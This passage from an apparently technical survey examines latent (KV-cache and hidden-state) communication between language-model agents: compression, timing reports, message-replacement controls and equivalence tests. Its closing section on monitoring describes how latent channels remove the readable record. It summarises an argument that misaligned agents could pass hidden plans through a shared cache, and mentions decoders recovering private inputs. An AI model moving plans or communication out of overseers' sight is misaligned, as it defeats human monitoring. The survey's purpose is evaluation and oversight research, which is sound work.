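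Other tasks may be more sensitive to compression. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* reports that, with Qwen3-4B, reducing the full cache to four bits lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points over five benchmarks, but by 6.7 points on HumanEval+. Selecting tokens with BackFill made the message even smaller and lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. Storing the selected entries in eight bits reduced the message to one-ninth the size of the full cache and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

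### Learning a summary

A trained network can also generate a new, shorter message. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) combines the latent steps of three agents that specialize in math, science and code. Each agent produces 40 vectors. A compressor takes these 120 vectors, along with the question and 64 learned placeholder vectors, and turns the placeholders into a 64-vector soft prefix for the receiver.

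The compressor is a transformer from the same family as the agents, without the output matrix. The agents stay frozen while it trains. In the first stage, it compresses one agent's message. The objective rewards it when the receiver predicts the correct answer and when the correct message works better than one from another example. In the second stage, it combines messages from two to six agents, some of which have read irrelevant documents.

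For Qwen3-4B, the 64 vectors take up about 330 kilobytes, while the original 120 take up 614. The message is smaller than LatentMAS's mostly because it contains vectors instead of cache entries, since the cache for the 120 latent steps alone would be 17.7 megabytes.

LatCom averaged 76.3% across seven benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 75.9% for LatentMAS and 75.6% for text. Passing on all 120 vectors gave 75.2%. Interlat's method, which compresses each agent's message separately, reached 74.4% with about the same number of vectors when Zhang and colleagues retrained it. Combining the agents' messages before compressing them seems to help, although the differences are small.

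LatCom was also 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS on average, and compression took only 0.12 seconds. However, output tokens fell by 70%, which probably accounts for much of the speed-up. The compressor was trained on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose answers are short, so its prefix may bias the receiver somewhat toward short answers.

### When less is enough

A full cache contains everything in any selection from it, so if a selection works better, the receiver must be using the full cache poorly.

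Irrelevant material is one likely cause. In the Wikipedia test, Ministral 3 14B answered 44% of the questions with every token from its senders, and 59% with either a quarter or a thirty-second of them. Gemma 4 12B's score fell from 62% with all tokens to 59% with a quarter and 45% with a thirty-second.

In the KITE tests, the full cache also seems to have disrupted the solver's writing. On HumanEval+ with Qwen3-4B, the solver's most probable next token had a probability of about 90% when it received one layer of the cache and below 50% when it received all layers. The paper suggests that the single layer filters out conflicting information. But the solver also reads the problem, so a smaller message may interfere less with its own work. Testing the solver without any message would distinguish these explanations, but the main results don't include that test.

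Some of the gains from compression disappear with larger models. On MBPP+, sending only the latent steps beat sending the full cache by 3.5 points with Qwen3-4B, but lost by 2.9 points with Qwen3-8B and 1.9 with Qwen3-14B.

Cutting the message is riskier when the receiver depends on it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* found that KVComm's selected layers recovered only about a tenth of what the complete context achieved. In the dense-alignment experiments, a receiver without the question needed most of the cache, while one with the question did well with ten of 288 groups. More bandwidth helps when the receiver lacks the content and the system can't identify which parts matter. A small message may be enough if the receiver already has the question or can request what it needs.

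### What a timing report has to include

A reported speed-up applies to the machine and workload on which it was measured. Liu asks for reports to state the hardware and how it is connected, the number of bytes sent, and whether the measured time includes packing and synchronization. The speed-up also depends on the batch size, the overhead of conversion or compression, and whether the text baseline is well tuned.

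Including transfer time can reverse a result. In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, all agents ran in one process, so sending the full 290 megabytes added no transfer time. The next table adds the transfer time for two connections, in seconds per problem. It treats the published volumes as totals for all three handoffs. The paper labels them as volumes per agent, but the 35.4 megabytes it gives for latent steps alone match the 240 entries sent across all three handoffs (40 + 80 + 120).

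| Message | One process (measured) | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 24.7 | 27.0 | 47.9 |
| Selected tokens | 24.9 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Selected tokens, fast BackFill | 26.0 | 26.5 | 30.9 |
| Selected tokens, exact BackFill | 31.8 | 32.3 | 36.7 |

Within one process, the full cache is fastest. At 1 gigabit per second, the fast version of BackFill is faster than the full cache, but the exact version isn't, because its compression takes about seven seconds. At 100 megabits per second, even the exact version is faster than the full cache. Leaving out either transfer or compression time could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

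The software also affects the speed. Honavar and GVSL report that handing over a 4-bit cache instead of rereading the text reduces the time to the first token from 1,030 to 397 milliseconds for an input described as 8,000 tokens long, though it actually had 3,877. The rereading baseline ran in llama.cpp, a program optimized for such hardware, while the handoff ran in PyTorch. Restoring an uncompressed cache in llama.cpp on the same laptop took 26.5 milliseconds, so the 4-bit handoff took about 15 times as long. At 476 tokens, the handoff saved only 20 milliseconds over rereading. All these times are medians of two runs.

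The time requests spend waiting depends on batch size. Rossi and colleagues submitted 50 questions at once to eight H100 processors. With Qwen3-8B, the median time to a complete answer was 612 seconds with text and 192 seconds with CacheBack. These times include queueing, which adds more delay with text because the senders are busy writing long reports. In a separate measurement on one H100, the senders took a median of 73 seconds to read their articles and write the three reports for a question. A user who asks one question at a time would save far less than 420 seconds, the difference between the two medians.

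The same experiments show why the text baseline needs tuning. With Gemma 4 12B as both sender and receiver, CacheBack took 201 seconds and text took 603. When the smaller Gemma 4 E4B wrote the reports, text took 138 seconds, which is faster than CacheBack, and its accuracy was 53%, compared with 52% for the 12B senders. CacheBack scored 59%, so it may still be the better choice for accuracy.

Finally, the timing should cover the whole answer. With Qwen3-8B, KITE sent 36 times less data than the full cache, but it took longer on five of the seven benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, it took 115 seconds per question instead of 88, because the solver wrote almost twice as many tokens.

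## Testing whether the receiver uses the message

When accuracy rises after one model starts sending internal states to another, the sender's information is only one possible cause. The channel also gives the receiver extra computation and often a longer input, and many methods add a trained adapter. Any of these can raise accuracy by itself. Cache-to-Cache, for example, kept most of its gain when the sender was a copy of the receiver. A message can also help by disturbing the receiver enough to change how it writes, whatever the message contains.

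In a multi-agent system, the prompts can also help. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect in LatentMAS's four-agent chain. In one version, the first three agents read their prompts and passed on the cache but took no latent steps. The table gives average accuracy (%) over seven benchmarks.

| System | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.1 | 79.1 |
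| Chain with prompts only | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| LatentMAS, 20 latent steps per agent | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Chain that communicates in text | 80.6 | 83.0 |

On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, LatentMAS reaches 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the single model and 90.7% for the prompts alone, without latent steps. The gain over the single model therefore doesn't show that communication succeeded. The prompts may help because each one repeats the question, and adding latent steps then lowers accuracy by 0.6 points.

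The large loss with Qwen3-8B comes mostly from the realignment matrix, which converts hidden states into input vectors. Yang and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy by removing it. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) says LatentMAS has no learned matrix by default, so the loss may not affect everyone who runs the released code. With Qwen3-4B, however, the latent steps lowered accuracy even without the matrix.

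### Encoding information and using it

Researchers who train agents to invent their own signals faced this problem earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signaling, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does.

In their experiment, two small networks played a game with a new random table of payoffs in each round. They exchanged signals and then chose their actions at the same time. Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's signal *m* reveals about its own next action *a*:

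$$\mathrm{SC}=\sum_{a,m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

An agent that picks two actions equally often and always sends a different signal for each would score ln 2, or about 0.69, while one that sends random signals would score 0.

In games with two actions, the trained agents scored 0.20, so their signals carried some information about their actions. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents with every signal replaced by a random one before the other agent saw it. The score was still 0.20, even though the original signals could not have influenced the other agent. They carried information about the actions because each agent computed both from the same layers, and with separate networks the score fell to 0.03. In the normal game, changing the signal had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of rounds.

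The signals were also redundant. Adding the signal to the payoffs, which both agents saw, barely improved a classifier's predictions of an agent's action. Two language models that read the same question also share information, which could make messages between them similarly redundant.

A language model's hidden state almost always identifies the whole prompt, so information from the prompt is nearly guaranteed to be encoded in it. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to recover a question's subject area from LatentMAS's states. The classifiers did almost as well on the first latent state as on text, but fell behind as more states accumulated. Such a classifier shows what a message contains, but the receiver may still ignore it, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out. To test whether the receiver uses the message, researchers have to change it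 and observe what the receiver does.

### The test as a procedure

The test needs access to the point where the message enters the receiver:

1. Run the sender on every example and save the messages.
2. Give the receiver each example's prompt with the matching message, and score the answers.
3. Repeat this with a replacement message, keeping the receiver, its prompt and its sampling settings the same.
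4. Compare the scores on the same examples.

Each replacement isolates a different quantity.

| Replacement | How to make it | What the true message's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No message | The receiver gets only its own prompt | The whole effect of the channel |
| Mismatched | Use the sender's message for another example | The value of this example's content |
| Irrelevant | Have the sender read useless facts in the same format | The value of the useful facts |
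| Zeros | Set every number in the message to 0 | The value of any real message, plus any harm from the zeros |
| Random | Use noise with the same mean and variance | Whether the receiver's answers depend on the message at all |
| Self-generated | Have the receiver produce the message with equal computation | The value of a separate sender |

The mismatched message is the key control because it is a real message from another example. With four examples, A could get B's message, B could get C's, C could get D's, and D could get A's. The receiver gets the same set of messages as before, so a difference in accuracy can't come from unusual numbers or a wrong format. Zeros and noise are unfamiliar input, and Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on such input even if the original message contained nothing useful.

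With accuracies written as *A*, the whole effect splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{none}}=(A_{\text{mismatched}}-A_{\text{none}})+(A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{mismatched}})$$

Suppose a receiver scores 60% without a message, 68% with a mismatched one and 70% with the right one. The right message adds ten points, but a mismatched one adds eight, so only two points depend on the content.

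Comparing against no message matters because a mismatched message can mislead the receiver. If the receiver scores 60% without a message, 40% with a mismatched one and 60% with the right one, the messages affect its answers but the right one doesn't improve its score. Inserting vectors can also lower accuracy regardless of what they encode. Cheng and colleagues placed 16 vectors before the prompt of a model that reviewed draft answers to 200 questions. Without the vectors, the reviewer corrected one more answer than it spoiled. With vectors that encoded the other model's decision, it spoiled 36 more than it corrected. With shuffled or random vectors, it spoiled 46 more than it corrected.

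A trained adapter needs an additional check because it may have memorized answers during training. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the answers to the test questions out of the training data. One of their trained methods for sharing activations appeared to perform best, but it failed a control test in which they gave it another example's states.

### Facts that only the sender has

If true and mismatched messages give the same accuracy, the receiver may not have needed the message, or the channel may be broken. Cheng and colleagues separated these cases by first testing LatentMAS on questions the receiver could not answer alone.

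The sender read four statements that paired made-up names with made-up signal words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw one of the signal words and had to choose which of four names went with it. The software generated new strings for the test, so no model could have learned them in training. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 500, as a range over three runs.

| Model | True cache | Facts as text | Irrelevant cache | Mismatched cache | Zeros |
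|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 498–499 | 492–494 | 105–120 | 37–55 | 17–20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 | 500 | 117–126 | 53–60 | 8–11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 499–500 | 500 | 110–117 | 62–75 | 43–50 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 420–431 | 499–500 | 108–129 | 115–124 | 0 |
| phi-4 | 499–500 | 500 | 110–125 | 63–67 | 0 |

Guessing would give about 125 correct answers, so the cache clearly delivers the facts. Text delivers them at least as well for most of the models.

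With a mismatched cache, taken from a different example, four of the five models scored far below chance because they used that example's facts. About 64% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct for the example the cache came from, compared with 21–23% when the cache was irrelevant.

The result also held when Cheng and colleagues put the facts into short paragraphs. Qwen3-8B again answered all 500 questions correctly with the true cache, and at most 33 with an irrelevant, mismatched or zeroed one. The low scores are below chance partly because many outputs contained no readable answer. With the zeroed cache, about three quarters of outputs ran to the length limit.

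The receiver probably got the facts from the cache entries for the sender's prompt, not from the latent steps that LatentMAS adds. When the software kept only the newest latent entries, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, whether the cache was true or mismatched. But only about 19% of those outputs contained a readable answer, so the test is inconclusive.

In a further test, the receiver got both a cache and the facts as text. It answered all 500 questions correctly whether the cache was true, irrelevant or mismatched.

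### Questions that the receiver can answer alone

On ordinary benchmarks, both agents see the same question. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions from each benchmark and ran each condition five times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | No message | True cache | Mismatched cache | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.36 | 90.76 | 89.24 | 92.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.64 | 88.28 | 88.08 | 95.76 |
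| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 92.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.64 | 96.60 | 96.96 | 96.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.20 | 75.20 | 74.80 | 60.52 |

With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the receiver is exactly as accurate with another problem's cache as with the right one. The cache still affects the receiver's answers, because random noise reduced it to at most two correct answers out of 500. With Qwen3-4B, passing the cache to the receiver lowers accuracy on ARC-Challenge by more than seven points.

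The MedQA results show why zeros are a poor control. Replacing the cache with zeros lowers the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowers it by only 0.4, so the larger drop is not evidence that the cache contains valuable medical reasoning. Of the 14.7 points, 3.7 are harm from the zeros, since the receiver scores that much higher with no message at all. Another 10.6 come from having any real cache, even one from a different question.

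That benefit seems to come mainly from getting the receiver to finish with an answer in the expected format. Without a message, 554 of the 2,500 outputs contained no readable answer, compared with 34 with the true cache. Among readable answers, about 82% were correct without a message and 76% with the cache. This drop doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver worse at answering medical questions, since the unreadable outputs may have come from harder questions.

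### Showing that a difference is negligible

An ordinary significance test can't show that two conditions are equal, because a small, noisy experiment would also find no significant difference. In an equivalence test, we choose a margin, δ, and test two hypotheses, that the true difference is −δ or lower and that it is +δ or higher. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ, we reject both at the 5% level and can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin.

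For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the true cache's lead over the mismatched one in the five runs was 0.4, 1.0, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.4 points. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.03, so the interval is

$$0\pm 2.13\times\frac{1.03}{\sqrt5}=0\pm0.98$$

where 2.13 is the standard factor for a 90% interval from five values. The interval is well within the margin that Cheng and colleagues had set in advance, which was 2.8 points.

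They took this figure from LatentMAS's reported average gain of 2.8% over text, reasoning that if the right cache adds less than 2.8 points over a mismatched one, its content can't explain a gain of that size. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed, including two with Qwen3-14B. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the right cache had a 1.52-point lead, which appeared in all five runs. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no advantage from the right cache, but its results varied too much to establish equivalence.

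The margin is generous, since the chain beat text by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points with the Qwen models. With a margin of 1.5 points, four of the seven combinations would pass, and MedQA and both Qwen3-4B tests would fail.

The intervals account for randomness in the receiver's answers but not for the choice of questions, which stayed the same in every run. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions also came from the benchmarks' training sets, and a model that had memorized some of them would need the message less. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with Qwen3-8B on 500 official test questions, the score was 0.64 points lower with the right cache than with the mismatched one, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

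More seriously, the audit did not include coding tasks. LatentMAS reported its clearest gains over text on MBPP+, a coding benchmark whose 378 problems were too few for the audit's design.

### KVComm and Cache-to-Cache

Cheng and colleagues also ran the test with made-up names on KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. They adapted KVComm to Qwen3-8B and sent the caches of 11 of its 36 layers. For Cache-to-Cache, they used the released fuser for sending from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 500 in each of the three runs.

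| System | True | Mismatched | Irrelevant | Zeros | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVComm | 165, 153, 156 | 111, 117, 111 | 127, 124, 106 | 126, 119, 119 | 499, 499, 499 |
| Cache-to-Cache | 114, 114, 117 | 104, 111, 126 | 99, 108, 113 | 29, 26, 35 | 499, 498, 500 |

KVComm scores 10.8, 7.2 and 9.0 points higher with the right cache than with the mismatched one, so some of the facts get through. Its lead over the irrelevant cache is about a tenth of LatentMAS's. But the comparison uses a weak setting of KVComm. In the original tests, KVComm usually scored higher with more layers, so selecting more layers might have delivered more of the facts here too.

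With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver scores no better than chance whether it gets the right cache or a mismatched one, and the differences between the two are +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that they detected no transfer of the facts, which is a weaker claim than saying the two conditions are equivalent.

One objection is that Cache-to-Cache was never meant for this, since its fuser trained only on inputs that both models had read.

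The paper's appendix answers part of the objection. Cheng and colleagues swapped the fuser's output, so the receiver got a normally shaped cache in every condition except zeros. They also repeated the test with the facts in paragraphs, after checking that both tokenizers split the text identically and that the facts, question and options were at the same positions. The result was the same. The receiver gave 56 to 64 correct answers with the right cache and 51 to 61 with a mismatched one, although only about half the outputs contained a readable answer. Misaligned tokens therefore can't explain the failure on the paragraphs. But the appendix doesn't specify what the receiver read at the positions where the sender had the facts.

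The test shows that this fuser can't be relied on to deliver new facts, but because of the objection, it doesn't explain the gains that Fu and colleagues reported for shared inputs. Wu and colleagues' test with another question's cache is more relevant to those gains because it used the fuser as intended.

### A smaller audit with self-generated messages

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS with the same two Qwen3 models on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MATH-500. For each question, they averaged the results of four mismatched messages of similar length. Each cell in the table gives the total effect of the channel in percentage points, then splits it into the effect of receiving any message and the effect of the right content. The figures for Cheng and colleagues are calculated from their accuracies above.

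| Model and benchmark | Zhang and Emu | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 | −1.60 = −3.12 + 1.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 1.67 = 3.96 − 2.29 | 0.64 = 0.64 + 0.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | −0.63 = −2.97 + 2.34 | −7.36 = −7.56 + 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.00 = −1.56 + 1.56 | −0.04 = 0.32 − 0.36 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67 | – |
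| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 10.00 ≈ 8.13 + 1.88 | – |

With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, receiving any message hurts performance, but the right content makes up for most of the loss, so the channel appears to do almost nothing. Both audits show this pattern, although the effects are two to three times as large in the smaller audit.

One possible reason even mismatched messages help on MATH-500 is that each answer, including the model's reasoning, was limited to 2,048 tokens. Hard problems can require more than that, and an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. If receiving any message at all shortens the reasoning, it would raise the score. Zhang and Emu don't report how many answers reached the limit.

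They also had the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation as the sender. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the receiver scored 2.0 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be due to chance. The receiver did better with a message about the right problem than with one about another problem, but it could evidently have produced the helpful content alone.

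With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the receiver scored 10.0 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20), which would suggest that a separate sender helps. But communication can't easily explain why a message about a different problem added eight points while the receiver's own message was no better than none. The test also had only 40 questions, so a difference of ten points is four questions.

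The other samples were small too, with 60 to 100 questions for Qwen3-4B and 40 to 60 for Qwen3-8B. The MATH-500 tests used a single run. Zhang and Emu set a one-point margin for calling an effect negligible, and none of the content or self-message effects they plotted for GSM8K and MATH-500 met it.

According to both audits, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the receiver uses the message's content, but the audits differ in how much they can rule out. Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers per condition and could exclude large content effects on the Qwen3 benchmarks they tested. However, their receivers scored above 92% on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge without help, so a message had little room to improve accuracy. The MATH-500 results don't rule out a content effect of several points on harder problems, for which the larger audit has no data.

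### Trained channels that pass

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes. A trained encoder compresses the sender's current state into four vectors of 128 numbers, and a second network converts them for the receiver.

The table gives accuracy in percent for three tasks that split the necessary facts between two agents. In the code task, one agent knows which entry to look up and the other has the list. QASC consists of eight-option science questions that each require two facts.

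| Task | No message | True | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of made-up facts | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 |
| Looking up a code | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| QASC | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

Gazzaev and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing one of the sender's facts and leaving the receiver's prompt unchanged. In the chain task, the receiver then chose the answer implied by the new fact 72.9% of the time.

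On QASC, the receiver scores 34.0 points higher with the right message than with a wrong one, but only 8.2 points higher than with no message, so most of the 34-point gap comes from wrong messages lowering the score. Training also rewarded the encoder for preserving the correct answer label, so the message may contain the sender's guess at the answer as well as its fact. A single message sent just before the receiver's decision worked better than four rounds of exchange (87.8% versus 80.8%). The study has no text baseline, so it shows that the channel works but not whether text would work better.

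A receiver can also use a cache placed alongside its own. Deng and colleagues repeated their test with blanked-out answers, but gave the receiver the cache of the copy that had read the full passage. With small trained adjustments to its attention, the receiver answered 69.5% of 200 questions correctly, compared with 20.0% when the answer was blanked out of the sender's passage too. When the receiver read the full passage itself, it scored 66.5%, which is not significantly different. The method failed when the sender was a GPT-Neo model, with the receiver scoring 4.0% when the sender's passage contained the answer and 3.5% when it didn't.

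*LatentPort* (2026) reports a successful transfer between models of different sizes, from 4 to 9 billion parameters, that combine a KV cache with recurrent states. In one experiment, the receiver's prediction loss per token was 2.84 with no transferred state, 1.99 with the right state and 3.18 with a shuffled one, as one would expect if the receiver uses the state's content.

### A checklist for claimed gains over text

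Even if a receiver uses a latent message, text might have worked just as well or better. Liu warns that the accuracy gains in this field are "vulnerable to publication bias and baseline mismatch". Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which latent messages matched text but never beat it. The following checks cover the most common problems.

1. Both senders should have the same information. If the latent sender knows the receiver's question, the text sender should know it too. Rossi and colleagues did this in their tests of CacheBack. If the latent message contains a whole document, the comparison should also include forwarding that document as text.

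2. Both systems should have comparable computation and training. A latent system with an adapter trained on the benchmark's own examples should face a text system trained on the same examples. The count of computation should include the sender's reading, the latent steps and any conversion.

3. The text message should be long enough to say what it needs to. LatentMAS's ablation with 128-token messages fails this check. Rossi and colleagues found in a first run on long documents that many text messages hit the length limit. They changed the evaluation to reduce this, partly by keeping only the easier questions, and did not tie the length of the text to the size of the latent message.

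4. The report should count unreadable and unfinished answers separately for every condition. Otherwise a message that only improves formatting can look like one that improves reasoning, as on MedQA. The opposite also happens. Yang and colleagues found that many of LatentMAS's failures on programming tasks were invalid code.

5. The test needs enough questions. Suppose exactly one of two systems is right on a share *p* of the questions, and the true difference in accuracy is δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, the number of questions must be about

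$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,p}{\delta^2}$$

   With *p* = 0.10, detecting a three-point difference takes about 870 questions. With 100 questions, the difference would have to be about nine points.

6. The receiver should also run with no message and with a mismatched one. If the mismatched message scores as high as the true one, the gain doesn't come from what the sender worked out about the question.

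## Reading and protecting messages that are not text

When agents communicate in text, their messages also serve as a record. People can read it to find where a plan went wrong, and software can scan it before the next agent acts. Liu calls this record both an audit log and a debugging surface. A latent message leaves only numbers, and Yang and colleagues warn that errors can then spread between agents without a written record.

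Some people see this as a reason to keep text. The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* responds to LatentMAS and argues that text was a useful bottleneck, because an agent that formed a plan against people's interests could pass it on only by writing it down, openly or in code. With a shared cache, the next agent could inherit the plan without anyone seeing it, and the plan might grow as agents pass it along. The post offers no evidence that this happens and calls for research on it.

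Yang and colleagues found that the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B agents fell from 79.5% to 64.3% as the number of latent steps per agent rose from one to 80. Long series of latent steps therefore seem to damage content more than they preserve it. But the cache also contains entries for everything that earlier agents read, and those entries stay unchanged.

Others reply that text is an unreliable record anyway, because a model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what determined its answer. Hidden states might reveal more, as theorems by Zheng and colleagues suggest for systems that meet the theorems' conditions.

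Text may misrepresent how the sender reasoned, but it is all that the receiver gets, so a monitor can read the whole message. With a latent message, the monitor has the same numbers as the receiver but still has to work out what they mean. Text can also become hard to read. Fernández de Lis (2026) reported in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in simulated worlds, but those agents had coined shorthand in ordinary text and were not exchanging internal states.

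### Turning vectors back into words

The simplest way to read a hidden state is to multiply it by the model's output matrix, as the model does before it picks a word:

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}(h\,W_{\text{out}}^\top)$$

If the output rows for "nine" and "six" are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the state (1, 0.5) gets a score of 2 for "nine" and 0.5 for "six", which give probabilities of 82% and 18%. For vectors that resemble input embeddings, the software can look up the nearest words instead, as CIPHER does after its last round.

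This projection shows what the model would write next, which may be a small part of what the state contains. It is less reliable for middle layers, because training fits the output matrix only to the last layer. It also doesn't apply directly to a KV cache, whose keys and values have different dimensions from the hidden state.

A decoder trained on pairs of messages and texts can recover more of what the sender had read. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained such decoders on caches that agents shared, and with Qwen3-4B they recovered private inputs with a success rate of 87%. Gazzaev and colleagues warn against treating a latent channel as a privacy mechanism.

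A monitor can recover the sender's input more easily than what the sender concluded from it, since whoever runs the system often has the input already. If the decoder is a language model, it may also produce fluent text that the message doesn't support. Yang and colleagues cite a cautious study of latent reasoning within one model, in which Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first test whether the model needs its latent steps and then try to recover a written trace that can be verified.

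### Splitting a message into sparse features

The individual coordinates of a hidden state rarely correspond to single ideas. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites the state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j f_j\,d_j,\qquad f_j\ge 0,\ \text{most } f_j=0$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $f_j$ is its strength and *b* is a constant vector. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many features. With *b* = 0 and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the state (3, 4) can be reconstructed from the third direction alone, at strength 5. A person labels that feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

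*Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents* (Wenzel, 2026) used this method to measure what text loses, comparing full hidden states, their sparse features, and text. The sparse features took up a twenty-eighth of the space of the full states. A probe identified the concept in question with 99.4% accuracy from the sparse features and 80.4% accuracy from text. Converting a message to text and back replaced 88% of the original features with different ones.

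Latent messages only matched text on the study's tasks, which involved concepts in several languages, and adding latent features to text didn't help. This goes against Wenzel's starting hypothesis that text discards valuable information, even though the figures above seem to support it. Wenzel concludes that the lost features mostly or entirely encode surface form. For example, translating a sentence could change features for spelling and grammar while the meaning stays the same. The negative result is more credible because Wenzel set out to prove the opposite, although latent messages might still have an advantage on deeper tasks.

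The study also fitted a rotation to align the representation spaces of Llama and Mistral. After the rotation, the closest match to a Llama representation was the correct Mistral one in 92% of cases. This linear alignment still lowered performance by 3 to 10 percentage points, and nonlinear methods reduced that loss.

An autoencoder can also learn from the messages themselves. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) trains one with 4,096 features on Vision Wormhole messages between two models. It measures both the reconstruction error and the task accuracy with the rebuilt messages. Measuring accuracy is useful because a small reconstruction error can still remove something the receiver needs. On the AIME exams, accuracy was 0% even with the original messages, so those exams can't show whether the features preserve anything useful.

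### What a probe does not prove

A probe detects only the properties it was trained to detect. Yang and colleagues used a probe to predict a question's subject from LatentMAS's states. The scores below are for predicting the subfield of graduate-level science questions from the planner's states in Qwen3-8B. Each score averages a measure of precision and recall over all subfields, and a probe with no information scores 6.1.

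| States available to the probe | Text agent | Latent agent |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| First 20 states | 62.1 | 22.6 |

The two probes had equally long inputs, so length alone can't explain the latent agent's drop. Detail fades faster than the general topic. On average across three agents, the 20 latent states retained 59% of the first state's signal about the broad field (physics, chemistry or biology) and 36% of its signal about the subfield.

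High probe scores can also occur without communication. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* identified the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from the hidden states of a four-agent system. The states also contained signs of whether the answer would be correct, but so did the states of single agents that had received no message. A high probe score is therefore no substitute for a test that replaces the message, like the one Zhang and Emu ran.

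### Meaning as a change in belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, included the listener in their definition of meaning. A vector and a phrase mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. If the speaker is in situation $x_a$ and the listener in $x_b$, the belief after message *z* follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)=\frac{p(z\mid x_a)\,p(x_a,x_b)}{\sum_{x'}p(z\mid x')\,p(x',x_b)}$$

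The best translation of *z* is the phrase *z′* with the smallest average difference in belief:

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z,x_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z',x_b)\big)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs.

Suppose a speaker has one of three equally likely shapes: a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. "Hexagon" makes the listener certain of the shape. "Many" leaves the hexagon and octagon equally likely, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. The method therefore translates "hexagon" as "many".

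If the listener only had to say whether the shape is large, "few" would be the better translation because it always leads to the right action, but it would also create a false belief. Andreas and colleagues want people to understand the system, so they match beliefs instead of actions. They also prove that this loses little performance. If the difference in belief is at most *D* and rewards run from 0 to 1, a rational listener's average reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, which is 0.2 for *D* = 0.02.

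The translation method was tested on small networks that had learned to exchange vectors of 64 numbers. In a driving game, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. A model of a human listener read the translated message and chose which of two situations the speaker was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages written by people. Translation worked better in games about colors and birds. For colors, the listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human ones.

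This method would be difficult to apply to language models. It chooses from a fixed list of phrases, and it needs an estimate of how likely the sender is to produce each vector in each situation. A sender that has read a contract could be in any of an enormous number of situations.

### A readable message next to the latent one

Hybrid designs keep some text. According to Liu's survey, they commonly use text for final answers and justifications, and latent messages for signals between agents. State-delta methods go further and keep the whole written exchange.

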